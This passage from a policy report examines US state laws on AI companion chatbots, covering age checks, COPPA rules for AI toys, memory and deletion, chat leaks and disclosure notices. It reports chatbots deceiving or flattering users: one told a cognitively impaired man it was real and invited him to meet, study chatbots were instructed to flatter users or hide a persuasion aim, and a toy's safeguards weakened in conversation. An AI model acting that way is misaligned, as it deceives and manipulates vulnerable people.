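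Most of the twelve states add "reason to know", which also covers an operator that overlooks obvious signs. A user who mentions homework, a school bus and being grounded may be a teacher telling a story, but a month of such conversations gives the operator reason to know the user is a minor. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge, because the law treats the operator as knowing what it should have worked out. California considered adopting this standard in SB 300. The bill's official summary described constructive knowledge, although the amended text used the words "actual knowledge".

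The "reason to know" standard is problematic because an operator can look for clues to a user's age only by analysing private conversations, and the clues are imperfect. In the study of Reddit posts, the language model that looked for such clues missed many posts by teenagers. A companion app has far more text per user and might do better, but it would also have to profile adults to find the children among them.

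Adam's Law instead requires an operator to determine each user's age or protect everyone as if they were children. The second option requires no proof of age, which may help privacy, but it would also switch off the companion's memory and cap daily use for adults. The operator could change those settings for a user only if it actually knew that the user was not a child. An app that sells memory as a premium feature will therefore almost certainly check ages. An operator that excludes minors altogether need only check ages and publish a description of how it does so.

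New York's 2026 law reaches a similar result in a more confusing way. It defines a "covered minor" as a user the operator actually knows to be under 18, wording that resembles the weak standard in SB 243. But the operator may offer the banned features only if it has also used an approved method to determine that the user is not a covered minor. A user whose age nobody has checked therefore gets the same protection as a child. The Business Council argued that the duty to check contradicts the actual knowledge standard. The two can be reconciled if the standard protects an operator that makes an honest mistake, such as when an approved method identifies a 17-year-old as an adult and the operator does not know it was wrong.

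Colorado and Georgia require commercially reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, though Georgia requires them only where they are proportionate to the risk of sexually explicit content.

### Device signals, face estimates and identity documents

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age bracket. For apps, California relies on the Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 along with two social media laws (Alajaji 2026, *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*). When someone sets up a phone or computer, the operating system asks for the user's age or birth date. It then gives apps a signal with one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. A companion app must request the signal when the user downloads and launches it. From then on, the law treats the operator as having actual knowledge of the user's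 bracket, so the operator can't ignore the signal.

The privacy risk is low because the app receives an age bracket but no name, face or document. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026) describes the signal as non-identifying. But nobody has to verify the age that the account holder enters. The signal should work well for a ten-year-old whose parent sets up the phone carefully, but it will fail for a 15-year-old who sets up an old phone alone and enters an age of 20.

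An operator can't rely on the age signal if it has clear and convincing information that the user's age is different, according to a legislative analysis in the California Legislature's *AB 1043*. An operator presumably has such information if its chatbot has acknowledged a user's fourteenth birthday. However, the developer is not liable if one person uses a device that signals another person's age. The operator would therefore receive an adult age signal for a child who borrows a parent's tablet, and it may have no duty to detect the error.

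EFF (2026), a digital rights group, opposes even this light method. It considers AB 1043 unconstitutional because the act would lead services to block young people from lawful speech. In July 2026 EFF welcomed the removal of the parts it found most objectionable from AB 1856, a bill to expand the act. The reduced bill became law on 10 September (CalMatters, 2026).

The signal doesn't help when someone opens a chatbot in a web browser. In that case, Adam's Law requires the operator to meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law, which is to have "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor. Eichen and Leong report that the attorney general's proposed rules accept face analysis, government identity documents and cryptographic proofs, but not a user's own statement. California would thus accept an unverified birth date entered on a phone but not the same date entered on a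 website. The distinction makes some sense because a parent may well be present when a child's phone is set up, but a teenager will quickly learn which route is easier.

Face estimation software is trained on photographs of people whose ages are known, and it estimates a user's age from a selfie. It can usually tell a seven-year-old from a 40-year-old, but faces change little from one year to the next, so many of its errors involve people within a few years of the age limit. An operator can require users to look at least 23, for example, which blocks more 17-year-olds but also more adults of 19 or 20. A teenager might also use an older brother's face. New York requires methods to guard reasonably against such tricks, but neither its statute nor Adam's Law sets a maximum error rate.

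An identity document gives an exact birth date but does not show who is holding it, so a careful service also compares the photograph with a live selfie. The service then has both the user's document and an image of their face. Some adults have no suitable document, and others will refuse to attach their legal name to an account they use for sexual or very personal conversations. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* cites the data breach at the chat platform Discord as an example of the security risk of age checks by individual services.

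New York tries to limit the drawbacks of age checks. Until the attorney general's rules on the checks take effect, operators must offer more than one method, and at least one must either avoid government documents or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. Operators can take a user's word only if the user says they are a minor. They must delete the information immediately after trying to determine the user's age, unless another law requires them to keep it. Deletion limits what a thief can steal later, but it doesn't protect documents intercepted during the check.

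A cryptographic proof of age could reveal less personal information. A trusted body, such as a state licensing office, checks a person's birth date once and issues a digital credential. The person's phone can then prove to a companion app that its owner is over 18 without sharing their name or birth date. This method still requires an initial document check, and the proof shows only that an adult holds the credential, so a child with access to an adult's unlocked phone might get through.

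### What errors do to a million users

An age check that sounds accurate can still make many mistakes. Suppose a companion app has 1,000,000 users and 10% are minors, close to the share that attorneys general reported among Character.AI's American accounts. Suppose also that the check catches 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults as minors. These two rates are illustrative.

| | Minors | Adults | Total |
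|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Users | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged as minors | 90,000 | 45,000 | 135,000 |
| Passed as adults | 10,000 | 855,000 | 865,000 |

The check misses 10,000 minors and flags 45,000 adults. It is right about 95% of adults, but one in three flagged users is an adult because adults outnumber minors nine to one. On an app where only 2% of users are minors, the same check would catch 18,000 minors and flag 49,000 adults, so nearly three-quarters of flagged users would be adults.

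A stricter check that caught 98% of minors and flagged 20% of adults would miss only 2,000 minors but flag 180,000 adults. The right balance depends on what happens to the adults it flags. Many legislators would accept that many flagged adults if each lost a companion's memory for an afternoon while appealing. The harm is much greater if an adult must upload a passport or lose a companion of three years, and it falls partly on the lonely adults whom companion laws are also supposed to help.

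The order of the checks matters for privacy. Asking everyone for a document would collect up to a million documents. If the service estimated age from faces first and asked for a document only when a flagged user objected, it would collect 45,000 in the original example, assuming every wrongly flagged adult appealed and no minor did. The operator would still have processed a million faces, so this order improves privacy only if the service deletes the images or analyses them on the user's own device.

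The ages of the 10,000 missed minors matter as much as their number. With face estimation, most would probably be 16 or 17, because minors of that age look most like adults. A device signal could miss a nine-year-old as easily as a 17-year-old if the child was using a parent's tablet. Even if both methods missed one minor in ten, the device signal would let more young children use a companion meant for adults.

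## Children's data: parental consent, retention and memory

An operator that knows a user is nine must follow COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, in every state. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended its COPPA rule in 2025 for the first time in twelve years. Operators had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

A nine-year-old girl might have a talking bear that connects to an app on her mother's phone. The toymaker runs the bear on another company's language model. One night the girl might hold down the bear's paw and tell it, "Dad moved out on Friday and I can't sleep."

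### One sentence, from the notice to deletion

Before the child says a word to the bear, its maker must send a parent a notice of what it wants to collect and publish a fuller notice online. Under the amendments in the Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), the notice to the parent must also explain how the company will use the information and why it would share any of it with third parties. The online notice must name those third parties.

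The maker then needs verifiable parental consent, which the amendments made easier to give. If a parent uses a payment card, the company no longer has to charge it. PRIVO, which certifies compliance with COPPA, had told the commission that at most 11% of parents chose the card method when they knew they would get a refund. The rule now also lists quiz questions that a 12-year-old in the household could not answer, and a photo ID that trained staff compare with a selfie. A text message with a second confirmation is enough only if the company does not disclose the child's information, because a child might reply. Most of these methods show that an adult agreed, but that adult could be an older brother rather than a parent.

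A talking toy bear's recording of a child's voice is personal information under COPPA. Since the 2025 amendments, so is a voiceprint, a numerical template that can identify someone by voice. A bear that uses a girl's voice to tell her from her brother is therefore handling a voiceprint. The Federal Trade Commission had proposed to cover all "data derived from voice data" but dropped the phrase because it might include data that can't identify anyone. Data that only measures how upset a child sounds is probably not a voiceprint.

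The amendments also turned an existing enforcement policy into a formal exception for voice recordings. A company doesn't need parental consent if it collects no other personal information, uses the recording only to answer the child's request, discloses it to nobody and deletes it immediately afterward. The exception fits a speaker that plays a song on request, but not a companion that links the recording to an account and saves a note about the child's father.

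Software then transcribes the recording. Deleting the audio at this point removes her voice, but the transcript still contains the family news and the account still links it to her, so COPPA continues to apply. The rule also forbids companies from requiring a child to disclose more than is reasonably necessary to take part in an activity, even if a parent consents. This limit works well for a quiz app, which doesn't need to know about her father, but a companion's whole activity is talking about her life, so almost anything she confides could count as necessary. The commission considered defining "activity" in 2025 but decided against it.

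The maker then sends the transcript to the company that runs the language model. The amendments require a separate parental consent before an operator discloses a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The bear can't reply without the model, so this transfer almost certainly needs no separate consent. The maker must still take reasonable steps to check that the company can keep the information secure, and must now get written assurance of this. The model itself may not be suitable for her. In a March 2026 letter to the FTC about AI toys (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), senators questioned why OpenAI, which doesn't intend ChatGPT for children under 13, had agreed to work with Mattel.

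The company that supplies the model might also want to train on what a child says. The Federal Trade Commission decided that disclosing children's information to train or develop AI is not integral to a service, so a parent has to agree to it separately, and the maker can't deny the child access if the parent refuses. But an operator that trains its own model on its users' chats doesn't disclose them to a third party. It has to state the purpose in its notices and get the ordinary parental consent, and the Commission's amendments don't appear to require anything more. A toymaker that uses another company's model therefore faces a stricter rule on training than a large AI company that builds its own. The difference matters because deleting a transcript does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

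While the maker stores the transcript, it must run a written security programme with a named employee in charge, a risk assessment at least once a year and regular tests. A small company's programme can be simpler, although children may tell its bear things that are just as private.

Finally, the maker has to delete the sentence. The current rule, eCFR's *Data retention and deletion requirements* (2026), lets an operator keep a child's information only as long as is reasonably necessary for the purposes it was collected for, and never indefinitely. The operator must publish a written policy that gives those purposes, the business need for keeping the information and a timeframe for deleting it. The rule sets no maximum period, so a maker that can show a business need could promise to delete chats two years after a child's last conversation. A girl who keeps talking to the bear until she is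 12 would then have the sentence about her father on file for about five years.

Her mother can ask the company to delete the information sooner and to stop collecting more. Either parent can also ask to review it. COPPA restricts what companies can do with children's information, but it doesn't keep that information private from parents. This is a problem when a child confides in the bear about her parents.

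### Where COPPA stops

COPPA doesn't cover anything a child says after turning 13, so it would not have protected Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died.

For younger children, COPPA's reach depends on the audience of the service or the operator's knowledge. A talking bear is plainly directed to children. An app that is directed to children, but not mainly to them, may ask users' ages and apply COPPA only to those under 13. The amendments define such services as "mixed audience" and require them to ask neutrally, without encouraging users to lie. The operator of a general chatbot for adults has no duties under COPPA until it actually knows that it is collecting information from a child. This gives operators an incentive not to ask users' ages, as California's SB 243 also does.

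COPPA can obstruct age checks because a selfie that a nine-year-old takes to prove her age is itself personal information from a child. In 2025 the FTC declined to create an exception for such selfies, but it has since tried to encourage age checks. Its $10 million settlement with Disney over YouTube videos includes a provision that rewards age verification, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Enforcement Lessons From Disney and Four Other FTC Children's Privacy Actions*.

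The largest gap is that COPPA hardly regulates what the bear says to the child. In 2024 the commission tried to narrow this gap a little by proposing that companies could no longer rely on certain exceptions to parental consent when they used children's contact details or device identifiers to prompt the children to come back, for example with push notifications. Advertisers and technology companies objected that this would restrict speech. The American Civil Liberties Union argued that the proposal contradicted the statute, which expressly lets a company respond more than once to a child's specific request if the parent has notice and can opt out.

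The commission dropped the proposal, though it said it remained "deeply concerned" about techniques that prolong children's time online. It also declined to adopt rules on other engagement techniques after one non-profit group asked it to cover AI chatbots. This was probably the right reading of a 1998 privacy statute, and it means limits on what an AI companion says to a child have to come from other laws.

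### Enforcement since 2025

The clearest recent case against a connected toy concerns location data rather than conversation. Apitor, a Chinese company, sells robots that children aged 6 to 14 program through a phone app. The app contained another company's software development kit, a package of ready-made code for functions such as notifications. The FTC alleged that this code let the other company collect children's locations without parental consent. Apitor agreed to a $500,000 penalty, as reported in Mealey's *Chinese Toymaker Settles FTC Claims Of Kids’ Location Data Sharing For $500,000* (2025). A federal court entered an order against the company, according to the Department of Justice's *Stipulated Court Order Resolves Allegations that Chinese Toy Maker Apitor Technology Co*.

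The Apitor case matters for AI toys because they depend much more heavily on outside code. A talking bear may use one company's software to recognise speech, another's to generate the reply and a third's to turn the reply into a voice. The case puts the toymaker on notice that it can be liable for data the other companies collect.

The FTC has done less about chatbots. It opened its study of companion chatbots in September 2025, within two weeks of announcing the Apitor settlement, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) noted. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced a COPPA penalty against the operator of a companion chatbot. Its case against the messaging app Sendit may be the closest model for one. The FTC combined a privacy claim with a deception claim, alleging that Sendit's operator unlawfully collected children's data and sent users messages from fake "people".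 Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies takes much the same approach.

Social media cases involve much larger sums. TikTok agreed to pay $400 million over children's privacy, according to CBS News' *TikTok to pay $400 million to settle claims* (2026). A month later a federal judge refused to approve a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier order against the company, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026), so the payment may not be final.

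### California's limits on memory, advertising and sale

Adam's Law covers everyone under 18. From 1 July 2027, it requires operators that admit children to turn off persistent conversational memory for them by default. Only a parent can turn it on, through an account linked to the child's, so a 14-year-old who signs up alone can't have it.

The final text, reproduced by GovBuddy, still allows some recall. A chatbot may use information it needs to keep the child safe, identify her or apply her preferences. The bear may therefore greet the girl by name. It is less clear whether it may use the fact that she "doesn't like talking about Dad", because that could count as either a preference or a memory.

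The law is looser for users aged 16 and 17. They can reopen an old conversation and continue it, as long as the operator doesn't use stored chats to build lasting profiles of these users. The operator may apparently also leave memory on by default for this age group if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its safety measures, for example by preventing the character from returning to risky topics. Because the permission to reopen old chats starts at 16, a 15-year-old may have to start a new conversation every time unless a parent changes the setting.

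Operators also may not use personal information from a child's chats to target ads at her, or show her ads based on her activity on other companies' sites and apps. They may still show labelled ads that fit the current session. If the girl tells a chatbot that she wants new football boots, it can show her an ad for boots, but it can't add the boots to a profile. Operators can't use her sentence about her father for advertising at all, because it expresses no interest in buying anything.

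Operators may not sell children's personal information. They may use or share it only as necessary to provide or maintain the service the child requested, protect safety and security, or meet legal obligations. This is stricter than COPPA on training, because a parent's consent doesn't permit other uses. An operator would have to argue that training its next model is necessary to "maintain" the current service, and that argument seems weak. The ban on sales comes too late to apply to the bankruptcy of Character Technologies, whose chat logs many attorneys general tried to protect.

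The right to sue covers only some of these duties. A child who suffers actual harm can sue an operator for leaving memory on, but only public prosecutors can act against an operator that sold her chats. None of these duties applies to an operator that officially excludes children, so they don't protect a 15-year-old who gets past the age check of an adults-only app.

### Switching off memory is not deletion

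Turning memory off stops the bear from using its notes about the girl's father. The company still has its copy of the conversation, which an employee, a hacker or a court can still read.

The June 2026 draft of Adam's Law would have set children's default to an "ephemeral mode", in which the operator permanently deleted conversations from its systems within 48 hours, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law keeps the limit on memory but drops the 48-hour deadline.

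| What the company does | Can the bear bring up her father next week? | Does the company still hold the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves memory on | Yes | Yes |
| Turns memory off, the default under Adam's Law | No | Yes, until it deletes the chat |
| Uses the draft's ephemeral mode | No | No |
| Deletes the chat but keeps the character's notes | Yes | Yes, in the notes |

The situation in the last row can mislead parents. Someone who clears a child's chat history may reasonably think the conversation is gone, but the bear can still use details from it, for example by asking how Dad is settling in.

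### What leaks show about stored chats

The case for deletion is that companies keep losing control of these conversations. In January 2026, WIRED reported that two security researchers had found that anyone with a Google account could log in to a web console for Bondu's talking toys. The console exposed more than 50,000 chat transcripts, covering nearly every conversation children had ever had with the toys, apart from those that parents or staff had deleted by hand. Bondu quickly fixed the flaw and said it had found no sign that anyone except the researchers had looked at the transcripts.

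Apps mainly for adults have had worse leaks. In 2024 an intruder copied users' chatbot prompts and about 1.9 million email addresses from Muah.AI, which offers sexual companions. In 2025 Cybernews found that two other companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had exposed about 43 million messages. VTech and CloudPets had made similar mistakes with children's messages a decade earlier, but people tell companion apps more private things than they recorded on those toys.

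These incidents show that stored companion chats leak. They don't show how often a leak injures a child, because nobody appears to have traced what happened to the families. The benefit of deletion is still easier to establish than that of almost any other duty on companion products, because it can be calculated without a trial. If a child has one conversation a day and the company keeps everything for three years, a single breach can expose 1,095 conversations. With a 30-day limit it can expose about 30, and with the draft's 48-hour limit about two. These lower figures assume that the company also deletes its backups and notes.

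### What is known about memory and attachment

There is much less evidence that memory makes children more attached. The idea is plausible, since a friend who remembers your bad week seems to care about it, and operators evidently think memory is valuable enough to charge for. The nearest research is on adults. In a 2024 study of CareCall, a South Korean service in which a chatbot phones socially isolated people, Eunkyung Jo and colleagues found that memory of earlier calls encouraged people to disclose more about their health and made the chatbot seem more familiar. But people can disclose more without becoming dependent, and the researchers interviewed only nine users.

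Other findings suggest that turning memory off may do little to prevent attachment. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, companion users warmed to a generic chatbot within three weekly sessions. The robot Miko 3 presented itself as a loving companion even with almost no memory. No published trial appears to have compared the same companion with and without memory among children, although an operator could easily run one by changing a setting.

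Memory could also weaken a chatbot's safeguards, a risk that California's conditions for older teenagers address. A character that stores last month's talk of self-harm may bring the subject up again. The evidence for this risk is also indirect. The teddy bear Kumma's safeguards weakened within single conversations, so a ban on memory between conversations would not have prevented that.

A chatbot without memory also has drawbacks. The girl might have to explain every night that her father has gone, or hear the bear suggest that she ask him for a bedtime story. This is a reason to let parents turn memory on, as California does. The evidence is weak on both sides, so keeping memory off by default is a defensible precaution for young children, but they may still become attached.

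### When a family needs the records

Deletion also destroys evidence. The parents of Adam Raine rely on the messages ChatGPT sent their son over several months, and a 48-hour limit would have erased nearly all of them before he died. It would also have erased any messages in OpenAI's favour, such as those that directed him to help.

Adam's Law requires an operator to keep part of this record, the conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it, for at least three years in a form that someone can export and use. The operator may not delete the child's account during that time. The duty begins when the operator has warned a parent of an imminent threat, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations" with the chatbot.

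That wording leaves unclear whether a letter from a bereaved family would count, or whether the operator has to learn of the death from the chats. When a child is in imminent danger, the law lets an operator offer a direct connection to a crisis line instead of warning a parent, and on a literal reading that choice doesn't start the three-year period. Families can't sue under Adam's Law if a company fails to preserve the records, although ordinary court rules require it to keep evidence once it expects a lawsuit.

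The duty also covers too little. A conversation in which a chatbot persuades a boy not to confide in his mother may never mention self-harm, so the operator could lawfully delete it. A jury that saw only the chats about suicide would miss how he came to rely on the chatbot.

COPPA doesn't prevent a company from keeping records for three years. The Federal Trade Commission accepted that a retention policy can allow for legal requirements, as long as it sets a reasonable period and explains the need. But keeping every chat for three years would help the few families who end up in court while exposing every other child to the risk of a leak.

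A company could reduce that conflict by moving older chats into a separate encrypted archive and deleting them after a fixed period. The character could not draw on the archive and employees could not browse it, but a parent or a court could have it opened. Neither COPPA nor Adam's Law requires such an archive, though it would have kept most of Bondu's transcripts out of the web console.

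## Telling users that the companion is not human

Every state companion law requires operators to tell at least some users that they are talking to an AI, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). A notice could help by correcting a user's belief that a person is writing the replies. It could also help users who already know they are talking to an AI by making them less attached to the chatbot or less easily influenced by it. A notice may have one of these effects without the other.

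### The forms of the duty

California has the weakest disclosure rule for adults. SB 243, reproduced in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires an operator to disclose that its chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. An app that sells itself as an "AI girlfriend" may therefore not have to notify adults. The statute doesn't specify how to apply the test, or whether a court should consider what a reasonable seven-year-old would believe. *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025), by the law firm Skadden, suggests that companies may want to give the notice anyway because users can sue.

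The July 2025 version of SB 243 was much stronger. It required companies to notify all users at the start of every conversation and every three hours after that, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Late amendments added the "misled" test and kept the three-hour reminder only for known minors. The bill lost some supporters because of these and other cuts, according to a later California Legislature analysis.

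New York's 2025 law requires that every user be told they are not communicating with a human, even those who already know (New York State Senate, *§ 1702. Notifications*, 2025). Users must get this notice, spoken or written, at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the conversation continues. An earlier New York State Senate bill would also have required bold capitals and a statement that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". The enacted law omits that statement, although a user can know that a chatbot isn't human and still believe that it loves them.

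| Form | Where | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only if a reasonable person would be misled | California | Everyone |
| Notice at the start, once a day | New York | Everyone |
| Reminder every three hours | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Everyone |
| Reminder every three hours | Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon, and California until the end of 2026 | Minors |
| Reminder every hour for minors and every three hours for adults | Connecticut, Washington | Everyone |
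| Reminder "periodically" | California from July 2027 | Minors |
| Ban on claiming to be human or sentient | New York from January 2027, California from July 2027, and most other states with companion laws | Minors |

Few people will ever see a three-hour reminder. Someone who talks to a companion for two and a half hours every evening would see New York's opening notice each day but never a reminder. Under the hourly rule in Connecticut and Washington, a teenager with the same habit would get two reminders an evening. Adam's Law sets no interval but requires language and a format suited to a child. It also ends a child's session after one hour by default, so operators will have to repeat the notice within that hour for it to have any effect.

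The bans on claiming to be human regulate what the character itself says. They address an obvious weakness of notices, which is that the character can contradict them. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion. New York's 2026 law bars a chatbot from suggesting to a minor that it is human or deceiving the minor about its lack of sentience, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. Digital Watch's *New York passes child protection law targeting AI companion chatbots* reports that the law also covers chatbots that pose as fictional humans in ways that could mislead a minor. This could affect much of the role-play on Character.AI.

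### How many users are mistaken

Most adults don't need a notice to know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) asked 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom who they had just been chatting with. Between 98% and 99% answered that it was an AI chatbot, even in the group that had seen no label. Nearly 30% of that group wrongly remembered seeing one. People who take online surveys may be unusually familiar with chatbots, but people who download a companion app are too.

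The rare exceptions can be serious. *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* (Luria, 2025) recounts a Reuters report about a cognitively impaired man who died after a fall on his way to meet a chatbot that had told him it was real and invited him to an apartment in New York City. California's test might not help someone like him, because a reasonable person might have seen through the claim. New York's notice would reach him, but he might still believe the chatbot instead. A ban on chatbots claiming to be real would protect him better, but the bans in California and New York don't cover users whom the operator has properly identified as adults.

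A notice at the start is worth having for the few users who think the companion is human. It costs operators almost nothing and inconveniences other users very little. Repeating it every few hours has to be justified mainly by its effect on users who already know the companion is not human.

### Flattery under a warning label

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels make people less susceptible to a flattering chatbot. The researchers recruited 2,800 people who had been in a dispute over something like excluding someone or meddling in someone else's business, and analysed the results from 2,610 of them. Each participant exchanged eight messages about the dispute with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

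One group saw no label, and the other three saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The first banner read, "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. The third added that such agreement had been shown to harm people's relationships and wellbeing. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, how much they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

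The table gives the difference between each group and the group without a label, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Under 0.08* | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Under 0.08* | −0.15 | −0.11 |
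| Feeling understood and cared for | Under 0.08* | 0.07 or less* | 0.07 or less* |
| Belief of having been in the right | −0.05* | −0.08* | −0.09* |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.03* | +0.06* | −0.01* |

The basic banner, which is very close to the notice New York requires, had no detectable effect. The longer warnings made people a little more suspicious of the chatbot and a little less keen to return, but these people felt just as understood and were not significantly more willing to apologise.

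The study doesn't quite prove that the longer warnings fail. Before starting, the researchers chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter. Their results don't rule out a small benefit, with the longer warnings reducing people's belief that they were right by about 0.2 standard deviations. A single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot also can't show how a label affects someone who has confided in the same character for a year.

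### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment on political persuasion, participants exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 British policies, supposedly on behalf of a campaign. The researchers told the chatbot to persuade people with facts and to conceal that it was doing so. They measured support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

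One group saw no label. A second group had to spend at least ten seconds on a card explaining that the chatbot was an AI, and then saw a banner throughout the chat. This notice followed the approach of Article 50 of the EU AI Act. For the third group, the card also explained that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and hide this aim. The card named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted some of the instructions word for word.

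Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the disclosure of intent. The study was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points from the AI label. Almost everyone (97.8%) remembered the label, so the result wasn't due to people missing it. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3), with an estimated reduction for each of the 60 policies. It also made people feel about five points colder toward the chatbot on a 100-point scale.

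This is the best result of any disclosure in these experiments, but it would be hard to reproduce on a companion app. The researchers tested the aim, the method and the concealment together, so they can't tell which part worked. They also warn that the effect may fade as people get used to the notice, and a companion user might see it every day. An operator would also have to describe its own intentions honestly.

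The flattery warnings in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues also described the chatbot's behaviour, yet they did not clearly reduce its influence. They may have been too vague, since a user who reads that a chatbot "may" agree with people who are wrong can easily assume that it is right this time. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, which a warning doesn't change. Most people can stay detached from an argument about tax policy more easily than from reassurance about a quarrel with their sister. Companions mostly offer reassurance, so the flattery experiment is probably the better guide to how their users would react.

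A comparable notice on a companion app might read, "This character has instructions to discourage you from cancelling." Neither New York nor California requires a notice like this, and nobody appears to have tested one. Requiring it might do more good by leading operators to remove such instructions than by informing users.

### Knowing it is an AI and liking it anyway

Neither experiment measured attachment over time. Studies of emotional support come closer to this, and suggest that people can know a chatbot is artificial and still value what it offers. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants chose whether to talk to a human or an AI, but did not always get the partner they had chosen. The AI did best with people who had chosen an AI. Its messages to them were no more empathetic than its messages to people who had wanted a human, so the difference seems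 to have come from how people received the messages.

Labelling a companion as AI may make it less comforting, though the findings conflict. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated relationship advice written by an AI above advice written by humans, however it was labelled. But about 31% of participants failed a check on whether they remembered the task, so the labels may have been too easy to overlook. Earlier experiments had found a bias against text labelled as AI. In a 2024 experiment, Yin and colleagues found that AI messages helped people feel heard, but less so when people knew an AI had written them.

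A chatbot's manner probably matters more than a label saying it is not human. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found that people felt closer to a chatbot that behaved more warmly, and that going from the least to the most warmth affected closeness nearly twice as much as the equivalent change in competence. An operator could therefore display every notice the law requires and still make its character more endearing with each update.

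### Whether reminders could do harm

In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argued that the reminders could do more harm than good. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument, which starts from the observation that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companions are artificial and become attached anyway.

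Some argue that reminders could increase attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip about them at school or work. Confiding in someone tends to make a person feel closer to them. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human might therefore encourage a user to reveal more. Those disclosures lack the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer (WUWM, 2026).

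Another concern is that reminding users that a companion isn't human could distress them. Some users feel comforted by a companion but sad that it isn't a person, and a reminder could make an isolated user feel more alone. In the most extreme case, a user might think of suicide as a way to join the companion in its reality. One young person who died by suicide expressed this wish in a final message.

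The evidence supports some of these steps much better than others. Several studies have found that attached users know that the companion isn't human, and decades of research link self-disclosure to closeness. Users have also described the mixture of comfort and sadness. But Laestadius and Campos-Castillo only infer that a reminder would make users confide more or feel worse, because they cite no experiment that sent reminders to attached users and measured the effects. The link to suicide is the most speculative, since a user's wish to join a chatbot doesn't show that a reminder prompted it. They mostly present these harms as possibilities and call for research on when to send reminders and when to pause them.

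The notice's wording matters for this argument too. In an interview with Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*, Campos-Castillo said New York's notice includes the statement that the companion cannot feel emotion. That statement comes from the earlier bill, and it would probably hurt a user in love with a chatbot more than the enacted wording does. The 2026 experiments are also mildly reassuring, because a plain AI label didn't make participants feel less cared for or less warmly toward the chatbot, but those participants had no relationship with it to lose.

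Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who supports reminders, had already answered part of the criticism in May 2025. He accepted that users know they are talking to an AI, but argued that they start to treat it as human and that a reminder "interrupts that process", as BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025) reports. The state's announcement, in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, also describes the reminders as a way to "interrupt extended use".

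Repeated reminders that the companion is an AI are easier to defend as a way to interrupt long sessions than as information users need. But a message such as "You have been chatting for three hours" might interrupt the user just as well without mentioning that the companion isn't real. Researchers could compare the two messages among existing companion users. Until they do, there is no good evidence that repeating the AI notice protects adults from dependence, and it could plausibly harm the loneliest of them, though nobody has tested this. Operators can reduce that risk by putting the reminder outside the conversation, since Laestadius and Campos-Castillo object particularly to reminders embedded in the chat.

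### Young children and teenagers

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described in the 1920s how young children attribute life to things that move, and a talking bear gives them much more reason to do so. A four-year-old can see that the bear isn't human but may still think that it is alive, that it misses her at night or that it will be lonely in a cupboard. Hearing New York's notice that she "is not communicating with a human" would not correct any of these beliefs.

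A child who talks to an AI toy bear needs to hear that it is a machine and has no feelings. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) cites interviews in which parents and experts recommended a short statement along these lines. It also cites earlier research in which openness about what an AI is led even young children to see it as less human and trust it less. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether a child would still believe the statement after a week of affectionate conversation with the toy.

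Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 284 children aged 11 to 15 and their parents. Each child read two short conversations in which a chatbot helped a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot used phrases such as "I care" and promised to always be there. In the other, it was supportive but more matter-of-fact, and said that AI doesn't have feelings.

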